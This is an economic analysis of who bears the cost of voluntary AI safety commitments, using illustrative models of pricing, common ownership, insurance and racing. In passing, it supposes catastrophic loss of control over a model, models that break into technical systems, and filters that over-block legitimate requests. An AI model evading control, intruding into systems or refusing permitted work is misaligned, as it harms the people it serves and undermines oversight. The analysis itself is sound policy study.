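# Who pays for voluntary AI safety commitments: the adopting developer or the whole sector

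## What AI developers have promised, what it costs and who might pay

Frontier AI developers train models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Since 2023, most of the large ones have publicly promised to test their models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to put safeguards in place before release. For most of that time, no law required these promises. A voluntary safety framework is a policy that a developer adopts and publishes without legal compulsion, describing how it tests for such risks, what safeguards it applies and when it would hold a model back. An adopter is a firm that makes a voluntary commitment, and a non-adopter is a competitor that does not.

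Keeping these promises takes money and time, and sometimes loses a developer customers. If the adopter bears this burden alone, each developer has a reason to wait for another to go first. If some of the burden reaches the rest of the sector, through investors who own several developers, insurers who cover them or customers who buy from them, the adopter gives up less, and its commitment is probably more likely to last.

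### From the 2023 pledges to the 2026 accord

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The seven companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). They also promised to guard their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could use to run it) and to tell one another how users got around safeguards. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noted that the companies did not explain how a bad test result would affect the decision to release a model. This omission matters for cost because a company that promises to act on its results may have to give up a product launch, in addition to paying for the tests. Ee and O'Brien also doubted how much force the pledges would have without legislation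 behind them.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for evaluating and reducing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). So at most twelve of the twenty companies had kept that promise by December 2025.

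Most of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which require the developer to apply stronger safeguards if tests show that a model can do some specified dangerous thing. In METR's comparison, nine frameworks contain conditions for halting a release, eight contain conditions for halting development, and six contain both. Cohere's contains neither. The wording also differs a good deal. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model whose critical risk it cannot reduce, while xAI described procedures that it "may utilize". Developers can revise these documents, and several have.

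The most recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a single page under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with six technology executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

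- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into technical systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what does not;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls;
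- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees to it that the company repairs the faults.

The page contains no penalty for a company that does none of this. The signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, they also did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, so a cursory audit and a thorough one could both meet the commitment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, considers the free choice of auditor a strength because it spares the industry a government licensing scheme. It also notes that the document doesn't say who decides whether a company's controls are "robust". This looseness makes the cost harder to measure, because six firms have made the same promise and one may spend many times what another does to keep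 it.

*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) says that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, and relays reports that Zuckerberg drafted the text. If he did, at least one signatory had some influence over how demanding the terms would be. Microsoft and Amazon had already published their own frameworks, so the term "adopter" only makes sense in relation to a particular commitment. Microsoft, for example, has adopted a safety framework but not the accord.

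On 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the signing, administration officials met the signatories to set dates, with SpaceX listed where the accord had xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a report of the White House's statement, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The statement doesn't name an auditor or specify any consequence for missing a date.

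### Five kinds of cost

Compliance cost is everything a firm gives up to keep a commitment. It excludes the cost of anything the firm would have done anyway. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. The accord's second layer may cost them almost nothing, while a developer without such a team has to build one.

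Direct spending is the easiest cost to see. Each signatory will pay the auditor it agreed to hire by the end of December, and its staff will spend time answering the auditor's questions. Testing also uses computing power that the developer could have put into training or sold to customers.

Safety commitments can also make a product worse or slower, which is harder to find in a developer's accounts. All twelve of the frameworks that METR compared include deployment mitigations, which limit who can use a model or what it will do for them. For example, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will sometimes block a vaccine researcher's legitimate question. If the developer has a second program check each answer before it goes out, every user waits a little longer.

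Holding back a finished model costs its developer sales. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their models for a voluntary review. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the review period had been cut from 90 days in an earlier version to 30. A developer that uses the whole period loses up to a month of sales. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, warned companies that build on frontier models that the review could also delay their access to new capabilities. These customers would bear part of the cost immediately, even if developers didn't raise prices. The delay may also affect only a few developers. In August officials told a handful of firms that they would not publish the review framework, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework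 close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) described worries that firms outside the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about it.

Lost customers are the users who leave because of the worse product or the wait. For example, a security company hired to break into clients' networks and find the weak points needs a model that will write attack code. If the adopter's model blocks such requests and a competitor's does not, the company will move its account. The competitor then gains the business that the adopter loses, whereas an auditor's fee does not go to a competitor.

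A public commitment also creates legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, might act against a developer that breaks one, and the Cato Institute welcomes this as a way to make a voluntary scheme more enforceable. For the developer, it is a liability that competitors with no public commitment don't have. Competition law adds another risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring observe that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. In some cases, though, the commitments could reduce a developer's legal risk. The Cato Institute expects audits to help courts tell recklessness from a true accident, so a careful developer might benefit from having that record after something went wrong.

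### What it means for a cost to spread

Cost incidence refers to who ends up worse off because of a cost, regardless of who pays it first. Economists who study taxes have long distinguished between the two. A shop hands sales tax to the government, but if it raises its prices by the full amount, its shoppers bear the tax.

People who say the cost of safety spreads across a sector may mean any of three things. Cost recovery means the adopter gets some of its money back, for example through higher prices, cheaper capital or lower insurance premiums. Cost matching means non-adopters end up with similar costs because customers, insurers, investors or the law require them to. Cost pooling means one investor or insurer is exposed to several rival firms, so one firm's cost is a small part of its total exposure.

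Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each make a profit of $100 million a year. Alder signs a safety pledge and spends $10 million a year keeping it, while Birch signs no pledge.

If Alder's customers are willing to pay $10 million more for the audited model, Alder recovers its full cost and Birch spends nothing. This works even if no investor owns shares in both companies. A bank that wanted an audited model gets something for the extra money, but a customer who didn't want one and has no alternative is worse off.

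Suppose instead that prices stay the same and a large buyer says it will deal only with developers that have an outside auditor. Birch now matches Alder's spending of $10 million. Alder is still $10 million down, but it is no longer at a disadvantage to Birch. The two developers aren't sharing the original cost, because the sector's total bill has risen from $10 million to $20 million.

Pooling requires neither of these. Suppose a pension fund owns 5 per cent of each company and Alder's founder owns shares only in Alder. Alder's $10 million safety spending cuts the founder's share of profit by 10 per cent. The fund's share of the two companies' profits falls from $10 million to $9.5 million, or 5 per cent. If Alder also loses customers worth $6 million in profit to Birch, the founder's share falls by 16 per cent in total. The fund's share still falls by only 5 per cent, because its gain at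 Birch offsets its loss from those customers leaving Alder. In both cases, Alder gets nothing back and Birch spends nothing on safety.

Birch may even benefit. If Alder's testing prevents an accident that would have turned the public against every AI company, Birch is free-riding, because it benefits without having paid. The Cato Institute raises a version of this problem, noting that it is unclear what would happen if a new frontier lab never signed the accord and ignored it. Courts might come to treat the signatories' practice as the standard for the whole industry, and the newcomer would then have to match it by law, but the Cato Institute expects that to take time. A rival that pays nothing is a free rider only if it benefits, so Birch is not free-riding when Alder pays for a filter that protects only Alder's own users.

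### What investors, insurers and customers would have to do

Investors pool the cost just by owning shares in several developers, but this does not necessarily change what any developer does. For matching, these investors would have to press Birch to adopt the controls Alder already has, and they would need enough votes or influence for Birch's managers to listen. For recovery, they would have to offer Alder capital on better terms because of its commitment.

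An insurer takes on a developer's possible losses in return for a premium. It could let Alder recover some of its cost by charging developers with audited controls lower premiums, or get other developers to match Alder's controls by refusing to cover any developer without them. An insurer that covers both firms also pools their accidents and legal claims. But liability insurance pays for harm and lawsuits, not audits, so this pooling doesn't spread most of the direct spending and delay between the firms.

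Customers would have to accept higher prices or demand safeguards. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a company adds to its price. If Alder's cost per user rises by $10 and its price by $4, pass-through is 40 per cent. Alder can sustain a price rise only if customers value the safeguards or cannot easily switch to Birch. For Birch to match the safeguards, large customers would have to write the same safety terms into their contracts with every supplier. The accord's signatories evidently hope for such a response, since they wrote that the four layers would give customers confidence in the technology. Crowell & Moring point out that the accord also refers to companies "deploying" frontier models, a far larger group than those that train them, and that nobody yet knows whether the deployers will adopt it.

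If the adopter had borne the cost alone, its profit would fall by roughly the full amount. Its prices, borrowing terms and premiums would be no better than they would have been without the promise, its competitors would spend no more on safety than before, and its owners would hold little or no stake in those competitors. A high price alone is weak evidence that customers are sharing the cost, because the adopter may already have had richer or more cautious customers before it made the promise. That would be a selection effect, a difference between adopters and non-adopters that existed before adoption and can be mistaken for its result.

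The accord's first deadlines offer a small test. The six signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and Microsoft and Amazon have made no such promise under the accord. If Microsoft and Amazon hire comparable auditors during 2027 and can show that a customer's contract or an insurer's policy required it, that would be evidence of matching. If they hire none, and the signatories' prices, premiums and financing terms do not improve, the signatories' own shareholders have probably borne the direct spending, though some of them may also own shares in Microsoft and Amazon. Even this comparison will be hard to interpret, because Illinois has legislated for safety audits and California for a process to validate AI auditors, and a firm that hires an auditor in 2027 may be preparing for the law.

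## Economic models of how one firm's safety cost reaches rivals, customers, owners and insurers

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws on economic theory and other industries because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Theory alone can't establish who pays, but a few simple models help clarify which facts would decide it, such as whether a safety cost grows with every sale or who has to pay after an accident.

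### Three developers selling the same product

Add a third developer, Cedar, to Alder and Birch, and set aside the profits they had before. The three sell an identical product, say a year's access to a model, and each decides how much to sell while taking the other two's sales as given. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the French mathematician who described it in 1838. The more the three sell in total, the lower the price:

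price = 100 − total output

Each unit costs its seller 20 to supply. If Alder sells one more unit, it earns the margin on that unit (the price minus 20) but pushes the price down by 1 on all the units it already sells. These two effects cancel when Alder's output equals its margin, and there it stops expanding. So each developer's output is the price minus its unit cost, and its profit is that number squared. Adding up the three outputs and putting the total into the price equation gives:

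price = (100 + the sum of the three unit costs) ÷ 4

With all three costs at 20, the price is 40, and each developer sells 20 units and earns 400.

Suppose Alder makes a safety pledge that adds 8 to the cost of every unit it sells. The price rises to 42, Alder's sales drop to 14 units and its profit drops to 196. Birch and Cedar, whose costs haven't changed, each sell 22 units and earn 484. The table also shows the result if all three make the pledge. Consumer surplus is the most customers would have paid for what they buy, minus what they actually pay.

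| Who makes the pledge | Price | Alder's profit | Birch's and Cedar's profit, each | Total profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Alder alone | 42 | 196 | 484 | 1,164 | 1,682 |
| All three | 46 | 324 | 324 | 972 | 1,458 |

When Alder acts alone, its cost rises by 8 and the price by 2, so pass-through is 25 per cent. When all three developers act, pass-through is 75 per cent. The gap widens as the number of competitors grows. With ten developers, a lone adopter would pass on 9 per cent of its cost, and all ten adopting together would pass on 91 per cent.

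Alder spends 112 on safety (8 on each of 14 units) but loses 204 because it also loses sales. Customers bear part of the cost too. Across the three firms, they pay 116 more in total than the same units would have cost at the old price, but 88 of that goes to Birch and Cedar, which spent nothing on safety.

Alder does better if customers value the pledge. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) lists higher demand, mainly through a better environmental reputation, as one way firms can profit from a voluntary agreement. If every customer would pay 4 more for Alder's product than for Birch's, Alder earns 289. If they would pay 8 more, Alder earns 400, the same as before the pledge, and above 8 the pledge increases its profit.

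All of this assumes that the safety cost rises with each sale, which is only partly true of AI. A filter that checks every answer costs more as use grows, but an auditor's fee or a round of testing before release costs about the same however many customers the developer has. Suppose Alder's 112 is a fixed cost of this kind. It doesn't affect the margin on one more unit, so Alder still sells 20 units and the price stays at 40. Alder earns 288, its rivals still earn 400 each, and pass-through to customers is zero, at least in the short run. This matters because the *International AI Safety Report* links high fixed costs and low costs per extra sale to competitive pressure against safety spending.

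Frontier developers' products also differ, and the firms compete on what their AI systems can do and how soon they release them. An economic model in which firms choose only how much to sell leaves out what a firm loses by releasing late. Models of racing include that loss directly.

### An owner with shares in all three

Suppose a fund owns the same percentage of Alder, Birch and Cedar. If only Alder makes the pledge, the three companies' total profit falls from 1,200 to 1,164, so the fund loses 3 per cent while Alder's other shareholders lose 51 per cent. If all three make the pledge, the fund loses 19 per cent. The fund can easily tolerate a pledge by one developer, but on these numbers it has a strong reason to oppose cost matching, which removes the gains at Birch and Cedar that offset its losses at Alder.

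Neither the fund nor Alder's founder would want the pledge unless safety brought some benefit. Suppose there is a probability *p* of an accident that wipes out the profits of all three developers, for example because the government shuts the industry down afterwards. Suppose also that Alder's pledge would prevent it. The second assumption is very generous, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

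Alder expects to earn 400 × (1 − *p*) without the pledge and earns 196 for certain with it, so it gains from pledging only if *p* is above 51 per cent. The fund expects 1,200 × (1 − *p*) without the pledge and 1,164 with it, so it gains if *p* is above 3 per cent. If *p* is between 3 and 51 per cent, the fund would want Alder to make the pledge, but a founder with shares only in Alder would refuse. Birch and Cedar gain from Alder's pledge whatever the value of *p*.

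The exact thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions, though the fund's stays well below Alder's in each of these versions:

| Version of the example | Alder gains if *p* exceeds | The fund gains if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 51% | 3% |
| The accident is equally likely to start at any of the three, and Alder's pledge prevents only its own | 76% | 8.5% |
| The accident destroys half of all profits | Never | 6% |
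| Alder pays for safety with a lump sum of 112 | 28% | 9.3% |

If the safety cost is a lump sum, Alder loses no customers to Birch and Cedar, so the fund has no gains to offset its loss. The fund's threshold is then exactly a third of Alder's, because the fund spreads the same 112 over three times as much profit. Much of the 17-fold gap in the first version came from sales moving between companies that the fund owns.

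The thresholds count only the developers' own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harm to third parties as a typical market failure, in which the cost of developing a product excludes part of its cost to society. Accident victims might want the pledge at probabilities far below 3 per cent, and a fund that considers only profits would also ignore their losses.

Most real companies have a mixture of shareholders, some with stakes in rivals and some without. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, give the general version of the theory. They assume that an investor cares about the total value of its holdings, and that managers maximise a weighted average of their investors' returns. It follows that the managers of firm *f* maximise:

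profit of *f* + the sum of κ × profit over all its rivals

Here κ is the profit weight, the value that *f*'s managers put on a dollar earned by a rival *g* compared with a dollar earned by *f*. At 0, managers care only about their own firm, and at 1 they treat the rival as if the two had merged. κ equals the sum, over all investors, of each investor's influence over *f* times their share of *g*, divided by the same sum calculated with their shares of *f*.

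For example, suppose the fund owns 10 per cent of each developer, each founder owns 20 per cent of his own company, and thousands of small shareholders own the rest. If influence is proportional to shares, κ is (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 0.2. Alder's managers would then count each dollar of a rival's profit as 20 cents and make the pledge once *p* passed 30 per cent. If the founders sold half their shares, κ would rise to 0.5 and the threshold would fall to 15 per cent. If each founder instead kept special shares that carried all the votes, κ would be 0 and the threshold would return to 51 per cent, however much of the industry the fund owned.

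Nobody knows which influence weights to use. Backus and colleagues point out that research on corporate governance gives little guidance, and most empirical work assumes that influence matches shareholding. A more basic doubt, raised in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management* (2021), is that managers, rather than investors, run companies and may not even know what else their investors own. Investors might be able to influence managers without instructing them, since a board could tie executives' pay less closely to their own firm's profit. But that is a much smaller step than getting managers to accept a 51 per cent fall in profit to protect a competitor.

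Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, in *Common Ownership in America*, calculated the profit weights that the theory implies for the large American companies in the S&P 500. The average rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. If companies acted on these weights, more than a tenth of them would have been deliberately moving profits to other firms by 2017, which the economists consider unrealistic.

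Common owners with this much influence could also harm customers. The thresholds above assume that the fund affects only Alder's safety decision. If it could also make the three developers set their output as one company, they would raise the price from 40 to 60, total profit would rise from 1,200 to 1,600, and consumer surplus would fall from 1,800 to 800. The fund would gain far more from the higher price than it stood to lose from the safety pledge. Backus and colleagues found in a simulation that one "maverick" competitor without shared owners, such as a private or foreign-owned firm, greatly weakens the effect of common ownership on prices. Such a firm would presumably also have no reason to make a safety pledge for the sake of the others' shareholders. How much any of this applies to AI depends on who owns the developers.

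### What the insurer can see

Insurers could cover the cost of safety through lower premiums, but only if they can tell which developers are safer. Suppose each of the three developers has an expected loss of 10 a year from claims (a 1 per cent chance of paying 1,000, for example), and an insurer charges each a premium equal to its expected loss. Alder then improves its controls and cuts its expected loss to 4.

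If the insurer can observe the improvement, it charges Alder 4 and keeps charging Birch and Cedar 10, so Alder saves the full 6. If the insurer can't tell the three apart, it spreads the total expected loss of 24 evenly and charges each developer 8. Alder then saves only 2, and Birch and Cedar save 2 each without having done anything, so the rivals get 4 of the 6 that Alder's work saved. If the controls cost Alder 5 a year, they pay for themselves only when the insurer can observe the improvement. With twenty developers in the pool instead of three, Alder's saving would shrink to 0.3.

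A rival insurer that learned how to assess controls could offer Alder a policy at 6 and still make money. The original insurer would be left with Birch and Cedar and would have to raise their premiums to 10. Competition therefore puts some pressure on insurers to set premiums that reflect risk, provided that somebody can measure that risk cheaply enough.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, are optimistic about this. They point to insurance against cyberattacks, where insurers lower premiums for good security and turn away customers whose security is too weak. Such refusals could lead to cost matching among developers. But they also note that it is hard to see inside an AI system and judge how vulnerable it is, and that many businesses build on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims in several industries at once. An insurer that expects to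 pay 24 in an average year may need to keep 3,000 available for a year in which all three developers fail together, and it will charge for that as well. Alder's premium would then depend partly on risks that its own controls don't reduce.

### Developers and the businesses that build on their models

A developer's customers are often businesses that compete with each other. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to its model to several such businesses. His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money, but sometimes it gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. The decisions come in this order:

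1. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. It bargains with each agency separately over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to do for its own purposes.
4. The agencies compete as in the Cournot example, by choosing how much to sell.

Safety training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns, and so lowers an agency's cost per sale. In the main version of the model, the agencies bear the whole cost of accidents. The developer still has a reason to spend on safety, because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer chatbot. It recovers its safety costs through that fee, even though it has no moral motive, no liability and no reputation at stake.

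The recovery is incomplete because the developer has already spent the money when it bargains with an agency, and the two divide the gains from the deal according to their bargaining power. Suppose they have equal power, the fee is a flat subscription, and the value of the developer's training data to an agency grows with the square root of its amount. If the agencies also do some training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer uses about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise everyone's joint profit. The agencies together would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for a benefit that goes to all. Fees per token (the chunks of text by which developers often charge) make the shortfall slightly worse, because they discourage use of the model and leave less to gain from making it safe.

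The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The Cournot example helps explain why. If Alder's unit cost is 28 and its rivals' is 20, Alder would gain 204 by having fewer accidents and so cutting its cost to 20. The three firms together would gain only 36, because the other 168 would come from Birch and Cedar. Competition for business made Alder's pledge expensive earlier, but here it gives Alder an extra reason to be careful, because accidents cost it more than safety does. A common owner's preference would also reverse, and it would now want less safety spending than the separate firms choose.

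Even here, competition has mixed effects, because more of it also cuts the agencies' profits and can give them less reason to invest overall. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety never reduces total safety investment, although a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market or discourage the agencies from using its model. By contrast, in the earlier model from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), where a specialist adapts a general-purpose producer's technology, a weak minimum could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Two reasonable models disagree on this basic point, which is a reason not to put much weight on either.

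A bigger limitation for studying voluntary safety frameworks is that Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and, as he says, excludes catastrophic risk. A travel agency notices when its chatbot gives bad advice and will pay to stop it. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the victims would mostly be other people. Tsoy's model also assumes that safety training never makes the product less useful, and its main version has only one developer. It can therefore show a developer recovering some of its cost from customers, but not what happens when those customers can switch to Birch.

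### Pledges made to keep a law away

Developers may also make a pledge because they expect something worse if they don't. Economists developed this idea for pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator who offers polluters a voluntary agreement while a law is pending. In the model, the more likely the law is to pass, the more pollution firms generally agree to cut. With several firms, free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

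*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) examines how firms divide the work of cutting emissions. In its simplest example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100, and cutting emissions by some amount costs a firm the square of that amount. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and threatens to tax both firms 4 per unit if they don't reach that target voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units at a cost of 4 and pay 32 in tax on the remaining 8, leaving it with 64.

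If both firms join the voluntary scheme, each cuts 2 units, pays no tax and keeps 96. But if one firm will join regardless, the other does better by staying out and keeping 100. The firm that joined must then make the whole cut of 4 units and earns 84. It still stays in the scheme, because leaving would trigger the tax and reduce its earnings to 64. The stable outcome is therefore one adopter and one free rider, though the theory doesn't determine which firm takes which role.

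With more firms, the stable number of participants is the smallest number that leaves each participant at least as well off as under the tax. Six firms with the same costs and a proportionally scaled target would need only two participants. The free riders gain most, nobody is worse off than under the tax, and the industry as a whole is better off. But the total cost of cutting pollution is higher than under the tax (16 instead of 8 in the two-firm example), because having a few firms make all the cuts is expensive.

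The result depends on the threat being much worse than the voluntary scheme. If the regulator threatened only to make each firm cut 2 units, with no tax, each firm would earn 96 under the law. Neither would accept 84 to prevent that, so the scheme would work only if both joined. An AI law that made the White House accord's four layers compulsory would be a similarly mild threat, and would give signatories little reason to make up for a developer that refused to sign. A licensing scheme that could block a model's release would give them a much stronger reason.

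Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that because getting a law passed takes effort, critics may decide it isn't worth the trouble if firms restrain themselves enough. In American data on toxic chemicals, releases fell as membership of conservation groups rose, which they interpret as firms responding to a greater threat of regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested the idea in experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If that holds for AI, a developer that stays out weakens the signatories' protection against strict regulation, which gives them a reason to put pressure on it.

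The pollution models assume that a factory can make up for its neighbour's emissions by cutting more of its own, because the regulator cares about the total. This assumption fits AI especially badly, because Birch's model is no safer however carefully Alder tests its own. Two careful developers out of six may be enough to discourage legislation, but they won't achieve the level of safety the legislation was meant to bring.

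### Rules that cost rivals more

When rivals also have to bear a cost, the adopter can end up richer than before, as Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They considered a dominant firm surrounded by many small competitors. When the small firms' costs go up, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more. A measure that raises everyone's costs therefore pays off for the dominant firm if the price it can get for its current output rises by more than its own average cost. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut rivals out of a market at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

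The same thing can happen among the three developers. Suppose Alder already has most of the controls that a new law would require, and complying adds 2 to its unit cost and 8 to Birch's and Cedar's. The price rises from 40 to 44.5. Alder's profit rises from 400 to about 506, and each rival's falls to about 272. With its rivals' unit costs still rising by 8, Alder would gain as long as its own rose by less than about 5.3. Customers usually lose, although Salop and Scheffman note that customers may gain if the standard makes the product worth more to them.

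Fixed costs, the subject of *Raising rivals fixed costs*, can have a similar effect by forcing a competitor out. Suppose a compulsory audit costs each developer 112, and Cedar, a newcomer without Alder's backers, can't raise the money. With only two sellers left, the price rises to about 47, and Alder earns about 599 after paying for its audit. Customers paid nothing towards the lump-sum cost when there were three developers, but they now pay heavily for it through the higher price.

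Salop and Scheffman's dominant firm doesn't describe frontier AI well, since several large developers compete, but their argument does bear on the accord, whose signatories are open to making its steps law. The signatories may want to stop others free-riding on their spending. Or, since many of them already had internal safety teams, they may expect a law to cost newcomers more than it costs them. If a law would add the same 8 to everyone's unit cost, the second motive disappears, because each of the three developers in the example sees its profit fall from 400 to 324. Figures on what an audit costs a large developer and a small one, relative to their sales, would therefore be better evidence of the signatories' interests than their public support for a law.

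## Models of a developer that slows down while its rivals do not

Alder may be able to recover an auditor's fee by raising its prices. Lost time is harder to recover. If Alder holds back for six months and Birch doesn't, Birch gains six months on Alder, and compensating Alder later wouldn't undo that. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The paper cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years, so a developer that paused would presumably still owe much of the money.

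Formal models of the problem date back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Two models from the autumn of 2026 differ on whether a developer that slows down can expect its rivals to do the same.

### Three developers and one prize

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three developers during what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has computing power that doubles every six months, and divides it between serving customers, safety research and capability research (making stronger models). The developer chooses a share for capability research that stays fixed throughout the period. At full speed that share is 50 per cent, with 5 per cent for safety, and the period lasts 18 months. Halving the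 capability share to 25 per cent adds only about four months, partly because the slower developer reaches the later stages with more computing power.

In Gan's scenario, a catastrophe at any one of the three developers, such as a loss of control over a model, wipes out all three. Part of the danger comes from each month spent running a powerful model and part from each step to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the ordinary level cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer there. If all three go at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

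Each developer tries to maximise:

payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (prize × chance of winning it + value kept in any case)

The prize is commercial leadership at the end of the period. Gan sets it at three times the value that each developer keeps whether it wins or loses, so the prize makes up half of everything at stake. The chance of winning depends on who arrives when. If *T* is the month in which a developer reaches the end of the period, Alder's chance is:

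e^(−κ*T*) for Alder ÷ the sum of e^(−κ*T*) for all three

Here κ measures how much an early arrival matters. It is unrelated to the profit weight in the theory of common ownership, which has the same symbol. Gan uses a κ of 0.075 per month. With that value, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55 per cent of the time.

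If everyone takes one month longer, the cumulative danger falls by an amount Gan calls the value of a month, *V*. In his scenario, *V* is high when developers race and falls as they slow down, so they slow down until another month of delay is no longer worth what they lose by waiting. How far they slow down depends on whether they decide separately or together.

If Alder alone takes the extra month, the danger falls by only *V*/*N*, where *N* is the number of developers, because the others' models are as dangerous as before. Alder pays the monthly discount rate *r* for waiting. It also loses κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* through worse odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake (here 0.5). Setting the benefit equal to the cost and multiplying by *N* gives the point at which a racing developer stops slowing down:

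*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A common rule delays all three together. The danger then falls by the full *V*, and nobody's odds of winning change, so the only cost is the wait:

*V* = *r*

With a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month, a month of delay is acceptable under the common rule if it removes at least 0.25 per cent of cumulative danger. A racing developer requires 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much. Of that, 0.75 percentage points come from *Nr* and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

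Under the common rule that is best for the developers, capability research almost stops, falling to 0.06 per cent of computing power. The takeoff period lasts 69 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, it could reduce that probability to 47 per cent at best.

### What Alder loses by slowing down alone

If Alder adopts the 0.06 per cent share and nobody else does, Birch and Cedar cut their own research from 50 to 35 per cent, because each now expects to win about half the time and so has more to lose from a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

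Under Gan's formulas, Alder's chance of the prize also drops from 33.3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because it arrives in month 69 and its rivals in about month 20. That gap of 49 months multiplies Alder's odds against each rival by about 0.025.

Alder's payoff falls by much less than that, because it keeps some value without the prize and is more likely to survive. Losing the prize cuts what it can expect at the end by 48 per cent, and the longer wait cuts the remainder by 12 per cent. The chance of survival rises from 25 to 43 per cent, which makes up for most of this loss. Alder ends up about a fifth worse off, while Birch and Cedar each more than double their payoffs. The research shares and catastrophe probabilities in the table are Gan's, and the other columns follow approximately from his formulas.

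| Alder's research share | Rivals' research share | Alder arrives later by | Alder's chance of the prize | Probability of catastrophe | Change in Alder's payoff | Change in each rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 months | 33% | 75% | none | none |
| 10% | 46% | 10 months | 19% | 68% | −1% to −2% | +40% |
| 5% | 44% | 14 months | 14% | 65% | −4% | +60% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 49 months | 1.3% | 57% | −21% | +115% |

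A moderate slowdown lowers Alder's expected value surprisingly little, but it cuts Alder's chance of leading the market by more than a third. Most of the benefit goes to Birch and Cedar, which did less. They gain far more than Alder loses, so they could in principle pay Alder to slow down. But the model has no such payments, and a deal of that kind between competitors would raise questions under competition law.

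An investor with equal stakes in all three would receive these gains without any deal. Its holdings would rise in value by about two-thirds if Alder alone nearly stopped, and would more than triple under the common rule. In the Cournot example, such an investor had a strong reason to oppose cost matching, because Alder's pledge was enough to prevent the accident and matching only added costs. In Gan's model, each developer's slowdown removes part of the danger, so the same investor would want all of them to slow down.

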